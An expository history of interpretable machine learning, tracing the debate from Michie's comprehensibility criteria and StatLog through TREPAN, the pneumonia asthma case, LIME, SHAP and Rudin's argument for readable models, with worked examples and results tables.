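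Later programs were designed to learn the pilot's goals too. Bain and Sammut's GRAIL learned some rules for these goals, such as the nose angle for a given height and distance from the runway, and others for how the controls affected the aircraft. Its take-off rules came to 65 lines, compared with 221 for the older trees, and it learned them from one flight instead of thirty. Its landing rules came to 680 lines instead of 8,542. The landing comparison overstates GRAIL's advantage, however, because the older trees had landed the aircraft, while GRAIL could so far only make a reasonable approach to the runway.

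Work on other tasks also supported separating what the operator wants from how the machine responds. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko found that learning an operator's intended path and the system's dynamics separately usually gave better controllers than copying actions directly. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut later reused learned manoeuvres in a flight plan that included new manoeuvres. The 1992 trees could not do this because they were tied to seven fixed stages.

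## How accuracy became the main standard, 1988 to 2001

In 1988 Donald Michie set out three criteria for machine learning, which he called weak, strong and ultra-strong. Only the ultra-strong criterion required people to be able to use what the machine had learned. Ten years later most researchers used a definition that did not mention people and judged a program mainly by its accuracy on unseen cases.

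### Michie's three criteria

Muggleton summarizes the criteria in *Inductive Programming*, a set of teaching notes. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses training examples to produce a model that performs better on later data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also communicate the model to people in an explicit form, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the model to be "operationally effective" for people, so that someone who studies it gets better at the task. Later researchers tested for this by measuring the explanatory effect, the gain over studying examples alone.

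The soybean program AQ11 met the weak criterion, since it diagnosed new cases accurately after training on old ones. A neural network that did as well would have met it too. AQ11 also met the strong criterion, because it printed its rules. One of them diagnoses charcoal rot if the leaves are not malformed, the stem is abnormal and its internal discoloration is black.

Michalski and Chilausky did not test whether AQ11 met the ultra-strong criterion. To do so, they would have had to give some people the rules and others the training cases, then ask both groups to diagnose new plants without a computer. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994) report in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* that the plant pathologist on the project eventually replaced his own rules with the machine's. He presumably found them usable, but this does not show how accurately he could apply them,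 or whether a beginner could.

A program can meet the strong criterion and still fall far short of the ultra-strong one. Quinlan's chess trees, for example, were explicit and made no mistakes, but Shapiro judged them opaque.

### Mitchell's definition

In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the definition of machine learning that most students are now taught. A program learns if experience E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. For AQ11, E would be the diagnosed cases, T the diagnosis of new plants, and P the share of correct diagnoses. Riddle (1998) used the same definition in lecture notes at the University of Auckland.

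Mitchell's definition of learning removed an ambiguity by naming the task and the performance measure. Samuel's draughts program could get worse against strong opponents by practising against weak ones, which made it hard to say whether it had learned. Under Mitchell's definition, it had learned to beat weak players but not strong ones.

Muggleton says that Michie defined machine learning by both accuracy and comprehensibility, while Mitchell defined it by accuracy alone. Researchers did use Mitchell's definition that way, but its wording allows other performance measures, which he called P. His examples of P included the percentage of games won and the distance a robot vehicle travelled before making an error. P could also be the average score of people who had studied the program's rules, which would bring the definition close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

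Michie had also put performance first in 1982, when he wrote that learning programs made information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. He treated intelligibility as a further aim. The definitions alone therefore cannot explain why comprehensibility disappeared from most experiments.

### Why researchers settled on accuracy

Michie's successors usually say that accuracy became the main standard because it was easier to measure than comprehensibility. To measure comprehensibility, a researcher has to recruit people, decide how long they may study the model, and write questions that show whether they understood it. Nobody tested a learning program against the ultra-strong criterion until almost thirty years after Michie proposed it.

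Shared datasets increased accuracy's advantage over comprehensibility as a standard. In 1987 David Aha, then a student at the University of California, Irvine, started a public archive that grew into the field's standard collection. Separate laboratories could download the same cases, with the correct answers, and compare their error rates. They could not compare comprehensibility this way, because that required people to read the models.

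Ease of measurement is only part of the explanation. If readable models had also been the most accurate, researchers who cared only about accuracy would have gone on producing them. But some of the most successful new methods produced models that were very hard to read. From 1986 many researchers trained neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to adjust every weight. In the 1990s others combined many models into an ensemble. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced bagging, which grows each of many decision trees from a different random sample of the training cases and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting trains each new model with more emphasis on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. A person might read any one tree in an ensemble but could not work out in their head the combined vote of hundreds.

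Published comparisons left out comprehensibility because it was hard to measure. Few researchers tried to put it back, because neural networks and ensembles performed so well that insisting on readable models would often have meant reporting worse results.

### What StatLog measured and what it left to opinion

StatLog, a large project funded by the European Community, tried to compare learning methods fairly. It ran about 20 methods from statistics, machine learning and neural networks on about 20 datasets, including credit applications, satellite images and head injuries. Researchers could tune a method only on the training cases. In the first phase, a less experienced user at another site then repeated each test. Michie and colleagues edited the book of results.

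The results tables listed error rates, running time and memory use, and ranked the methods by their error on the test cases. No family of methods ranked first on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the class of the most similar stored case, often ranked first outright and occasionally ranked last. Decision trees tended to do well on the datasets where it did badly, such as some of the credit data.

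Even these measurements had to be interpreted with care. In one credit dataset, 1,000 of the 20,000 customers were bad risks, so a rule that approved everyone had an error rate of 5%. Most of the decision-tree programs did worse than that when trained on data with too high a share of bad risks. *Statlog Datasets*, a web page that collects later results on the same data, also warns that many figures, including some from StatLog itself, are single numbers with no standard deviation. A small difference in rank could therefore be due to chance.

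The project's editors rated each method from 1 to 5 on how easily people could understand the classifier it produced. The project did not measure comprehensibility, and the editors said that some of their ratings were subjective. Most of the decision-tree programs got 5, linear discriminants (a kind of weighted sum) got 3, and all but one of the neural networks got 1. The editors separately rated how easily people could understand the method itself. Nearest neighbour got 5 for the method and 1 for the classifier, because its principle can be explained in one sentence but its learned model is the whole collection of stored cases.

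Each method had a single rating for all the datasets, regardless of the size of its models. Cal5 generally grew much smaller trees than other tree programs, and AC2 generally grew much larger ones, yet both got 5. StatLog also found that the tree programs were about equally accurate. Someone choosing between them could therefore often have picked the smaller tree with little loss of accuracy, but the ratings did not show which programs grew smaller trees.

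In their chapter of the StatLog book, Michie and Cao Feng argued that a learned classifier needed "mental fit" as well as a good fit to the data. People had to find its concepts meaningful and be able to apply it in their heads. Michie and Feng held that even an accurate classifier was not ordinarily acceptable as machine learning without mental fit. They warned that some of StatLog's methods were called machine learning "by courtesy and convenience only".

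Michie and Feng's best example of mental fit was KARDIO, a set of rules for interpreting electrocardiograms that Ivan Bratko and colleagues published in 1989. A program had learned all the rules from cases generated by a logical model of the heart. Michie and Feng put the accuracy of commercial statistical systems at 80% to 90% and rated KARDIO higher, reasoning that its rules could be wrong only if the model was. They inferred this from how Bratko's team produced the rules, not from tests of both kinds of system on the same patients.

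### Breiman's case for opaque models

Defenders of opaque models usually argued that they made better predictions. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman argued that scientists could also learn more about nature from them.

Breiman thought nearly all statisticians assumed a simple form for the process behind the data, such as a weighted sum with random error, and then estimated the weights. A much smaller group treated the process as unknown and looked for whatever function predicted best. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. His random forests, which combine many trees that each consider a random selection of features at each question, got A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

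Leo Breiman objected to treating prediction and understanding as alternatives. He wanted reliable information about how the outcome depends on the features, and he saw a readable model as only one way to get it. If a model predicted poorly, its readable weights might misrepresent the real relationship, even though they described the model accurately.

Readable models that fit the same data about equally well could also support different explanations of it. Suppose a scientist wants the best weighted sum of five features chosen from thirty. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and many may fit the data almost as well as the best one. A scientist who published only the best model might conclude that its five features were the ones that mattered, even though a slightly different sample would have produced another five.

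Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 features each. About 21% of the patients had died, so a rule that always predicted survival would have that error rate. Logistic regression, a standard method based on a weighted sum, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. To find out which features the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the patients left out of each tree's training and recorded how much the errors increased. Shuffling two of the features increased errors the most, and these were not the two that had seemed most important in the regression. A forest that used either feature alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better.

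This is good evidence that an accurate opaque model can correct a misleading readable one, but weaker evidence that scientists can do without readable models. The most useful finding was that one feature provided nearly all the predictive power, and a doctor can understand that without knowing anything about the forest. The opaque model was valuable here because it led to a simple description that the conventional analysis had missed.

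In a published reply, the statistician David Cox pointed out that people often need to predict what will happen under conditions quite different from those in the data. Accuracy on held-back cases is little help then, because those cases come from the same conditions as the rest of the data. Someone who understands the process that produced the data has some basis for judging whether a prediction will still hold.

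### Extracting a tree from a trained network

Some neural network researchers wanted to keep a network's accuracy and also produce a description of it that people could read. Alexander and Mozer's program matched the weights of individual units to rules. TREPAN, the program in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, instead ignores the weights and queries the network for its outputs. It can therefore work with any network or with another kind of opaque model.

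TREPAN builds a decision tree as follows:

1. It runs the training cases through the network and replaces their original labels with the network's outputs. The tree will therefore learn to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
2. It chooses which branch to extend next. For each branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of cases with 10% disagreement scores 0.04. One that receives 10% of cases with 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first.
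3. It makes up extra cases that would reach the branch and gets the network's output for each. It considers at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, before it chooses a question.
4. It finds the best single question, using a measure related to ID3's information gain, and then tries to improve it by adding conditions. "Is blood pressure high?" might become "are at least two of these three readings high?"
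5. It ends a branch when it is confident that at least 95% of the cases reaching it belong to one class. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

Ordinary tree programs such as C4.5 have to choose the lowest questions in a tree from very few examples, because each question divides the training cases into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this problem by inventing as many cases as it needs. However, it draws the value of each feature separately, so it may combine values that never occur together in real life. The tree then has to match the network's behaviour on patients who could not exist, and may match it less closely on real ones.

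Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on cases held back from training in four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. They made the voting task harder by removing the votes on one bill. They used the term fidelity for the share of cases on which the tree and the network gave the same answer.

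| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with network | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

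The trees TREPAN extracted were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, although on promoters the advantage over C4.5 could have been chance. TREPAN's more flexible questions do not explain its advantage, because ID2-of-3, which used the same kind of question but learned from the data alone, was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks. The advantage must have come from the network, the invented cases or the way TREPAN grew its trees.

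The promoter result shows that a tree can be fairly accurate and still describe the network poorly. The two disagreed on about one case in seven. There were only two possible answers, so one of them was right each time they disagreed. The accuracy figures imply that the tree alone was right on about 6% of all cases and the network alone on about 9%. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network's answers would often have explained an answer the network had not given.

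Whether disagreement between extracted rules and the original network is a problem depends on the purpose of the rules. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* adopts the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou's distinction between extracting rules *using* neural networks and *for* neural networks. In the first case, the network only helps to produce an accurate, readable model that will replace it, so accuracy matters most and disagreement with the network may even be welcome. Agreement matters more when people will keep using the network and need an account of its behaviour. Later post-hoc explanation methods have the same problem.

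Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and measured the size of the trees instead. TREPAN's trees always had fewer questions than C4.5's. But one TREPAN question could list several conditions, and when they counted every condition, TREPAN's promoter tree had 23.8 conditions and C4.5's had 11.2. They argued that their trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but nobody had read the trees and answered questions about them, so the experiment supports only a claim about size.

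### Are simpler models more accurate?

Researchers who wanted readable models could use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation, as their one argument that did not depend on readers. The principle seemed to imply that a simple model would also predict better, and if it did, nobody would have to choose between accuracy and comprehensibility.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999) that people were confusing two principles. The first is that if two models are equally accurate on unseen cases, we should choose the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two models are equally accurate on the *training* cases, we should choose the simpler one because it will probably be more accurate on unseen cases. Domingos accepted the first principle and rejected the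 second.

The prediction seemed to have mathematical support. Suppose a program chooses from a fixed list of N models and finds one that classifies all m training cases correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on new cases from the same source is no more than:

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,000 possible models, 200 training cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 5%. With a million possible models, it is about 8.4%. A shorter list gives a better guarantee, whatever the size of the models on it. A list of 1,000 enormous decision trees, fixed before anyone saw the data, would give the same guarantee as a list of 1,000 one-line rules. Restricting the list to short rules improves the guarantee only because there are fewer short rules than long ones.

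Experiments also counted against the prediction that simpler models would be more accurate on new cases. In 1996 Geoffrey Webb added branches to finished C4.5 trees without changing how they classified any training case, and the larger trees were often more accurate on new cases. Boosting researchers found that an ensemble could keep improving on new cases as it grew, even after it made no errors on the training cases.

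Other evidence favored simple models. Holte found in 1993 that rules using a single feature came within a few percentage points of full decision trees on most of the commonly used datasets. Michie and colleagues considered the case for pruning trees overwhelming. Domingos thought pruning could help for a different reason, because it limits the number of models a program tries. A program that tries a great many models will probably find one that fits the training cases by luck, and this can happen with simple models as well as complicated ones. Holte's result shows that many of the standard datasets were easy, which is useful to know before choosing an opaque model, but it does not show that simplicity itself makes a model accurate.

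Domingos had already tried to find out how much accuracy a readable model had to give up. His program CMM, which he described in 1997, trained an ensemble, used it to label invented cases, and learned a single set of rules from the result, much as TREPAN did with a network. On average, the rules kept about 60% of the accuracy that the ensemble had gained over an ordinary rule learner. They were also typically two to six times as complex as the ordinary learner's rules, so a reader would have had more to take in.

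## Explaining opaque models or replacing them, since 2015

The asthma error that Lipton describes dates from the mid-1990s, when a rule-learning program trained on hospital records produced a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records showed this pattern because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) retold the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, and it became a standard argument for models that people can read.

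### Where the asthma rule came from

The rule came from a project to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. Each model picked out the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. Whether the models picked out 10% or 60% of the patients, their error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The neural network had about 600 weights, and the researchers noted that it was difficult to inspect or amend. The smallest model used nine facts about a patient and ten numbers.

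Accuracy alone was a poor measure of these models. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the rule learner, which produced rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". When they weighted false "low risk" and false "high risk" predictions equally, the rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly but labelled 422 of the 451 who died as low-risk. When they weighted a false "low risk" thirty times as heavily as a false "high risk", accuracy fell to 44.6%, but 99% of the patients labelled low-risk survived.

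Neither paper prints the asthma rule, which is known from Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project. He recalls that the neural networks were the most accurate models and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they could not find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them correct it by changing one weight.

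The rule-based system was less readable than the story suggests. Its final rule sets contained 204 rules on average, and when rules conflicted on a patient, the system used voting to settle the prediction. A doctor could spot one alarming rule in the list but could not easily work out what the rest would predict after that rule was removed.

The researchers had also recognised the general danger without reading any model. Their records covered only hospital patients, so both papers depended on the assumption that people who did well in hospital would do well at home. The readable rule helped the team identify one group for whom this was false, asthma patients.

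### An additive model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, which a standard formula converts to a probability. Logistic regression has the same structure but allows only straight lines. Here the program builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that curve's feature, so the curve can bend to fit the data. The program then searches for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the pneumonia model has 56 terms. A person can inspect each term as a graph or heat map.

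The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1, so if nothing else about the patient changes the total, it is −0.85 and the risk is 30%. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma term subtracts 0.4 (a figure chosen for illustration), the risk falls to 22%. A doctor who knows why the term is negative can set it to zero, which restores the 30%, or change it to +0.4, which gives 39%.

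The doctor cannot tell from the data which correction is right, because the data include no asthma patients who stayed at home. But deleting asthma from the records before training could be worse. The program might then learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, which many asthma patients have, and the word "asthma" would not appear in the model.

The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason that asthma did. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where no patient had a recorded rate. Whoever coded the records had entered all normal readings as zero.

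Caruana and colleagues compared the model with others by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a newer set of records with 3,956 features.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
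| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs ranked first on one task and matched boosted trees on the other. The table leaves out the old neural networks, but a conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model performed as well as the best of them on the pneumonia data. Both additive and opaque methods have since improved, but these results showed that the 1990s team did not have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one.

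A readable curve only describes the model. In the curve for age, the predicted risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting either jump as causal.

The model for returning patients had 4,456 terms, far more than anyone would read, so the researchers listed the terms that contributed most for each patient. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. Such a list can be read directly from an additive model's terms, but an opaque model has no such terms, so the list has to be constructed by another method.

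### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of any model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar cases. TREPAN had imitated a whole network with one tree, whereas LIME tries to be right only near the case in question. It works as follows:

1. It describes the case in parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
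2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, and runs the opaque model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the opaque model's outputs, using no more than a fixed number of parts, such as ten words.

If f is the opaque model and x the case, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

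L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L is the total squared difference between the outputs of f and g over the altered copies, with each squared difference multiplied by the copy's weight, πₓ. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which for text rules out any sum that uses more than the permitted number of words.

Suppose a model gives a risk score of 80 to anyone with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. We want to explain the score of a patient who has both.

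| Version of the patient | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 1 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0.37 |
| Cough only | 0 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.14 |

The best-fitting sum is about −43, plus 58.5 for fever, plus 58.5 for cough. With equal weight on all four versions, the sum would be −20 plus 40 for each symptom. Both calculations use the same opaque model, so the difference comes from a setting that LIME's user chooses. The sums give the patient 74 and 60 instead of 80, because no weighted sum can reproduce a score that is zero unless both symptoms are present.

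Ribeiro and colleagues knew of such limits. They point out that if a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the prediction, because the tone covers the whole image. They suggest telling the user how well the simple model fits the altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the explanation adds uncertainty. For example, a second run draws different copies and may pick different words.

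Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected what a model computed, by applying LIME to models whose workings they could read. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews, with no more than ten words affecting any one answer. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for small models, but it cannot establish the same rate for a large network, because nobody has a list of the right words to compare with LIME's explanations.

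LIME revealed that a classifier sorting newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was right about 94% of held-back messages but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about religion. Removing many of the misleading words before training lowered accuracy on the held-back messages to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%. As in the asthma case, the held-back data had the same misleading pattern as the training data.

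### Shapley values: dividing the credit

LIME's dependence on its settings led other researchers to look for a principled way of dividing a prediction among features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the values of a case's features one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

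Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate how credit is averaged over the order in which features become known. Their example model scores a patient 80 for having both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. If we first learn that a patient has a fever, the expected score rises to 40, because half of such patients also have a cough. Learning that the patient has a cough then raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. These shares are reversed if we learn about the cough first, so each symptom averages 30 points.

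Adding 10 points to the model for anyone with a cough changes the average score to 25 and the score for both symptoms to 90.

| | Original model: fever | Original model: cough | Changed model: fever | Changed model: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever revealed first | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Cough revealed first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value (average) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The shares add up to the distance from the average, which is 60 points in the original model and 65 in the changed one. Cough matters more in the changed model, and its share is higher. An older method for trees assigned credit only in the order in which the tree checks the symptoms. The original tree checks fever first and the changed tree checks cough first, so under that method cough's share would drop from 40 to 25 even though cough has more effect in the changed model.

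For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee adapted a proof that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature add more to the output.

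The proof does not settle what it means for a feature to be unknown. In the example, we averaged over all patients, but we could instead compare the patient with someone who has neither symptom. In the changed model, fever would then get 40 points and cough 50, because the comparison starts from 0 instead of 25. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that several competing methods exist, and that their designers often justify them with axioms because the results are hard to test.

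Related features cause a worse problem. Suppose a model uses only cough, scoring 80 with it and 0 without, and that half the patients have both cough and fever while the rest have neither. Knowing that a patient has a fever then reveals the cough. A patient with both symptoms scores 40 points above average, and if SHAP takes the relationship into account, it attributes 20 of those points to fever, although the model doesn't use it. If SHAP treats the symptoms as independent, it correctly attributes nothing to fever, but the calculation has to include patients with a fever and no cough, who do not exist. Lundberg and Lee allow independence as a simplifying assumption. It is the better choice here for finding out what the model computes, but may not be for studying the disease.

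Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. According to *midr* (2025), a model with M features needs 2^M evaluations for each case, or about 70 trillion for the 46 pneumonia features. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a model as LIME does, with a particular set of weights. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut that explained one output from 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds.

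Either method could probably have exposed the asthma problem in the old neural networks if someone had asked about patients with asthma. But neither would have let a doctor correct one term without changing the rest. Caruana (2017) told an audience that even a medical model with an AUC of 0.95 was unsafe until an expert could understand and edit it.

### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

The United States military's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the early work on explaining opaque models. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three problems the agency wanted to solve: how to learn models that are easier to explain, how to design the display for an explanation, and what people need psychologically from an explanation. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions that users should be able to have answered,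 including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" LIME and SHAP mainly address the "why" question.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme as it ended and concluded that no single method of explanation suited all users, because their needs differed. People preferred systems that provided explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. DARPA had hoped to enable users to understand, trust and manage these systems, but the retrospective supports only the narrower claim that explanations can help some people with some tasks.

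### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought that much of this effort was misdirected. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that if an explanation always gave the same answer as the opaque model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it sometimes gave a different answer, it would be wrong about the model in those cases, and a person facing a decision about bail or surgery would not know whether their case was one of them.

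One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use age in a way their model could not represent, in which case some of the apparent effect of race might be an effect of age. The company that owns COMPAS keeps the formula secret, so outsiders could not check.

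She contrasted COMPAS with a rule list learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it for errors in seconds and argue that its rule about young men is unfair.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded part of Rudin's dilemma in 2016. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they asked only that it be accurate near the case it explained. An explanation can meet that standard without being able to replace the model. Defenders of post-hoc explanation add that even an incomplete explanation can reveal a fault, as LIME did with the newsgroup classifier. This is a good reply when engineers are looking for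 errors, because they can check what they find by changing the data and testing again. It is weaker for the defendant, who gets a single explanation and cannot test it.

The other common reply is that some tasks have no readable model of equal accuracy. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a dog from raw pixels, for example. Rudin's group responded by developing image networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on tasks such as identifying birds. A reader can see that the network matched a bird's wing to a wing in a training photograph, but not why the two received a high similarity score, because that score comes from many layers of weights.

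Lipton's point that people use "interpretable" for several distinct ideas applies to both sides. A person can apply the Florida rule list in their head. The pneumonia model has too many terms for that, 56, but a doctor can read and edit each one. The hospital-return model is too large to read through, but it gives an exact list of contributions for each patient. Lipton adds that a weighted sum can also be hard to read, because it often needs heavily processed features to match a network's accuracy. Rudin accepts that the meaning of interpretability depends on the field, so her rule is clear about what to avoid but doesn't settle which of these three models would be readable enough for a particular decision.

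### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation of an opaque model can look convincing but depend little on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the map each time. This erased what the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Simple maps based on the network's gradients did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which a program can find without a trained network.

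Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures could be due to the kind of images used in these tests. If the object to be recognised also has the strongest edges in the image, two quite different networks may produce similar maps. The check is therefore more useful for finding reasons to doubt a method than for ranking methods. Passing it is weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

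Someone could deliberately fool LIME and SHAP, because both rely on altered cases that often look unlike any real one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a program can learn to tell the difference. Their classifier decided purely by race for real defendants' records and by a harmless feature for records that looked artificial. LIME's explanations usually named the harmless feature, and SHAP was also fooled, though less consistently. A regulator who could only query such a model might approve it, whereas a reader of the Florida list would see any rule about race at once.

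### What readability costs in accuracy

The announcement for DARPA's programme included a chart on which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Rudin called it fictional because its axes had no units and it wasn't drawn from any dataset. She expected that for most problems with meaningful, well-organised features, a readable model could be about as accurate as any other.

Her theoretical argument starts from the fact that many models can fit the same data almost equally well, which Breiman had seen as a reason to distrust any one of them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr develop the argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). If the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best is large, they argue, it is likely to include a simple one. On datasets where this set seemed to be large, different learning methods tended to reach similar accuracy.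 Similar accuracy across methods may therefore suggest that a readable model is worth looking for, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. A model that is simple in form may still use features that mean nothing to its readers.

In the same year Xin and colleagues published a program that, for datasets of modest size, lists every small decision tree within a chosen margin of the best. A doctor could then reject the trees that treat asthma as protective and keep one that is nearly as accurate as the best. Having many nearly equal models, which Breiman saw as a difficulty, becomes useful here, as long as nobody mistakes the chosen tree for a discovery about the disease.

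Recent comparisons on tabular data, where each case is a row of named features, mostly support Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned seven kinds of additive model and seven other common methods, then compared them on twenty datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Readable models can still be less accurate than opaque ones, even if there is no strict trade-off. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets and includes an additive model descended from Caruana's. Boosted trees and neural networks, often combined into ensembles, ranked highest, along with networks pre-trained on many other tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported in 2025 that one of these pre-trained networks, TabPFN, beat carefully tuned boosted trees on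 datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The gap between the best opaque methods and the best readable ones may therefore have widened again on small tables, which are common in medicine.

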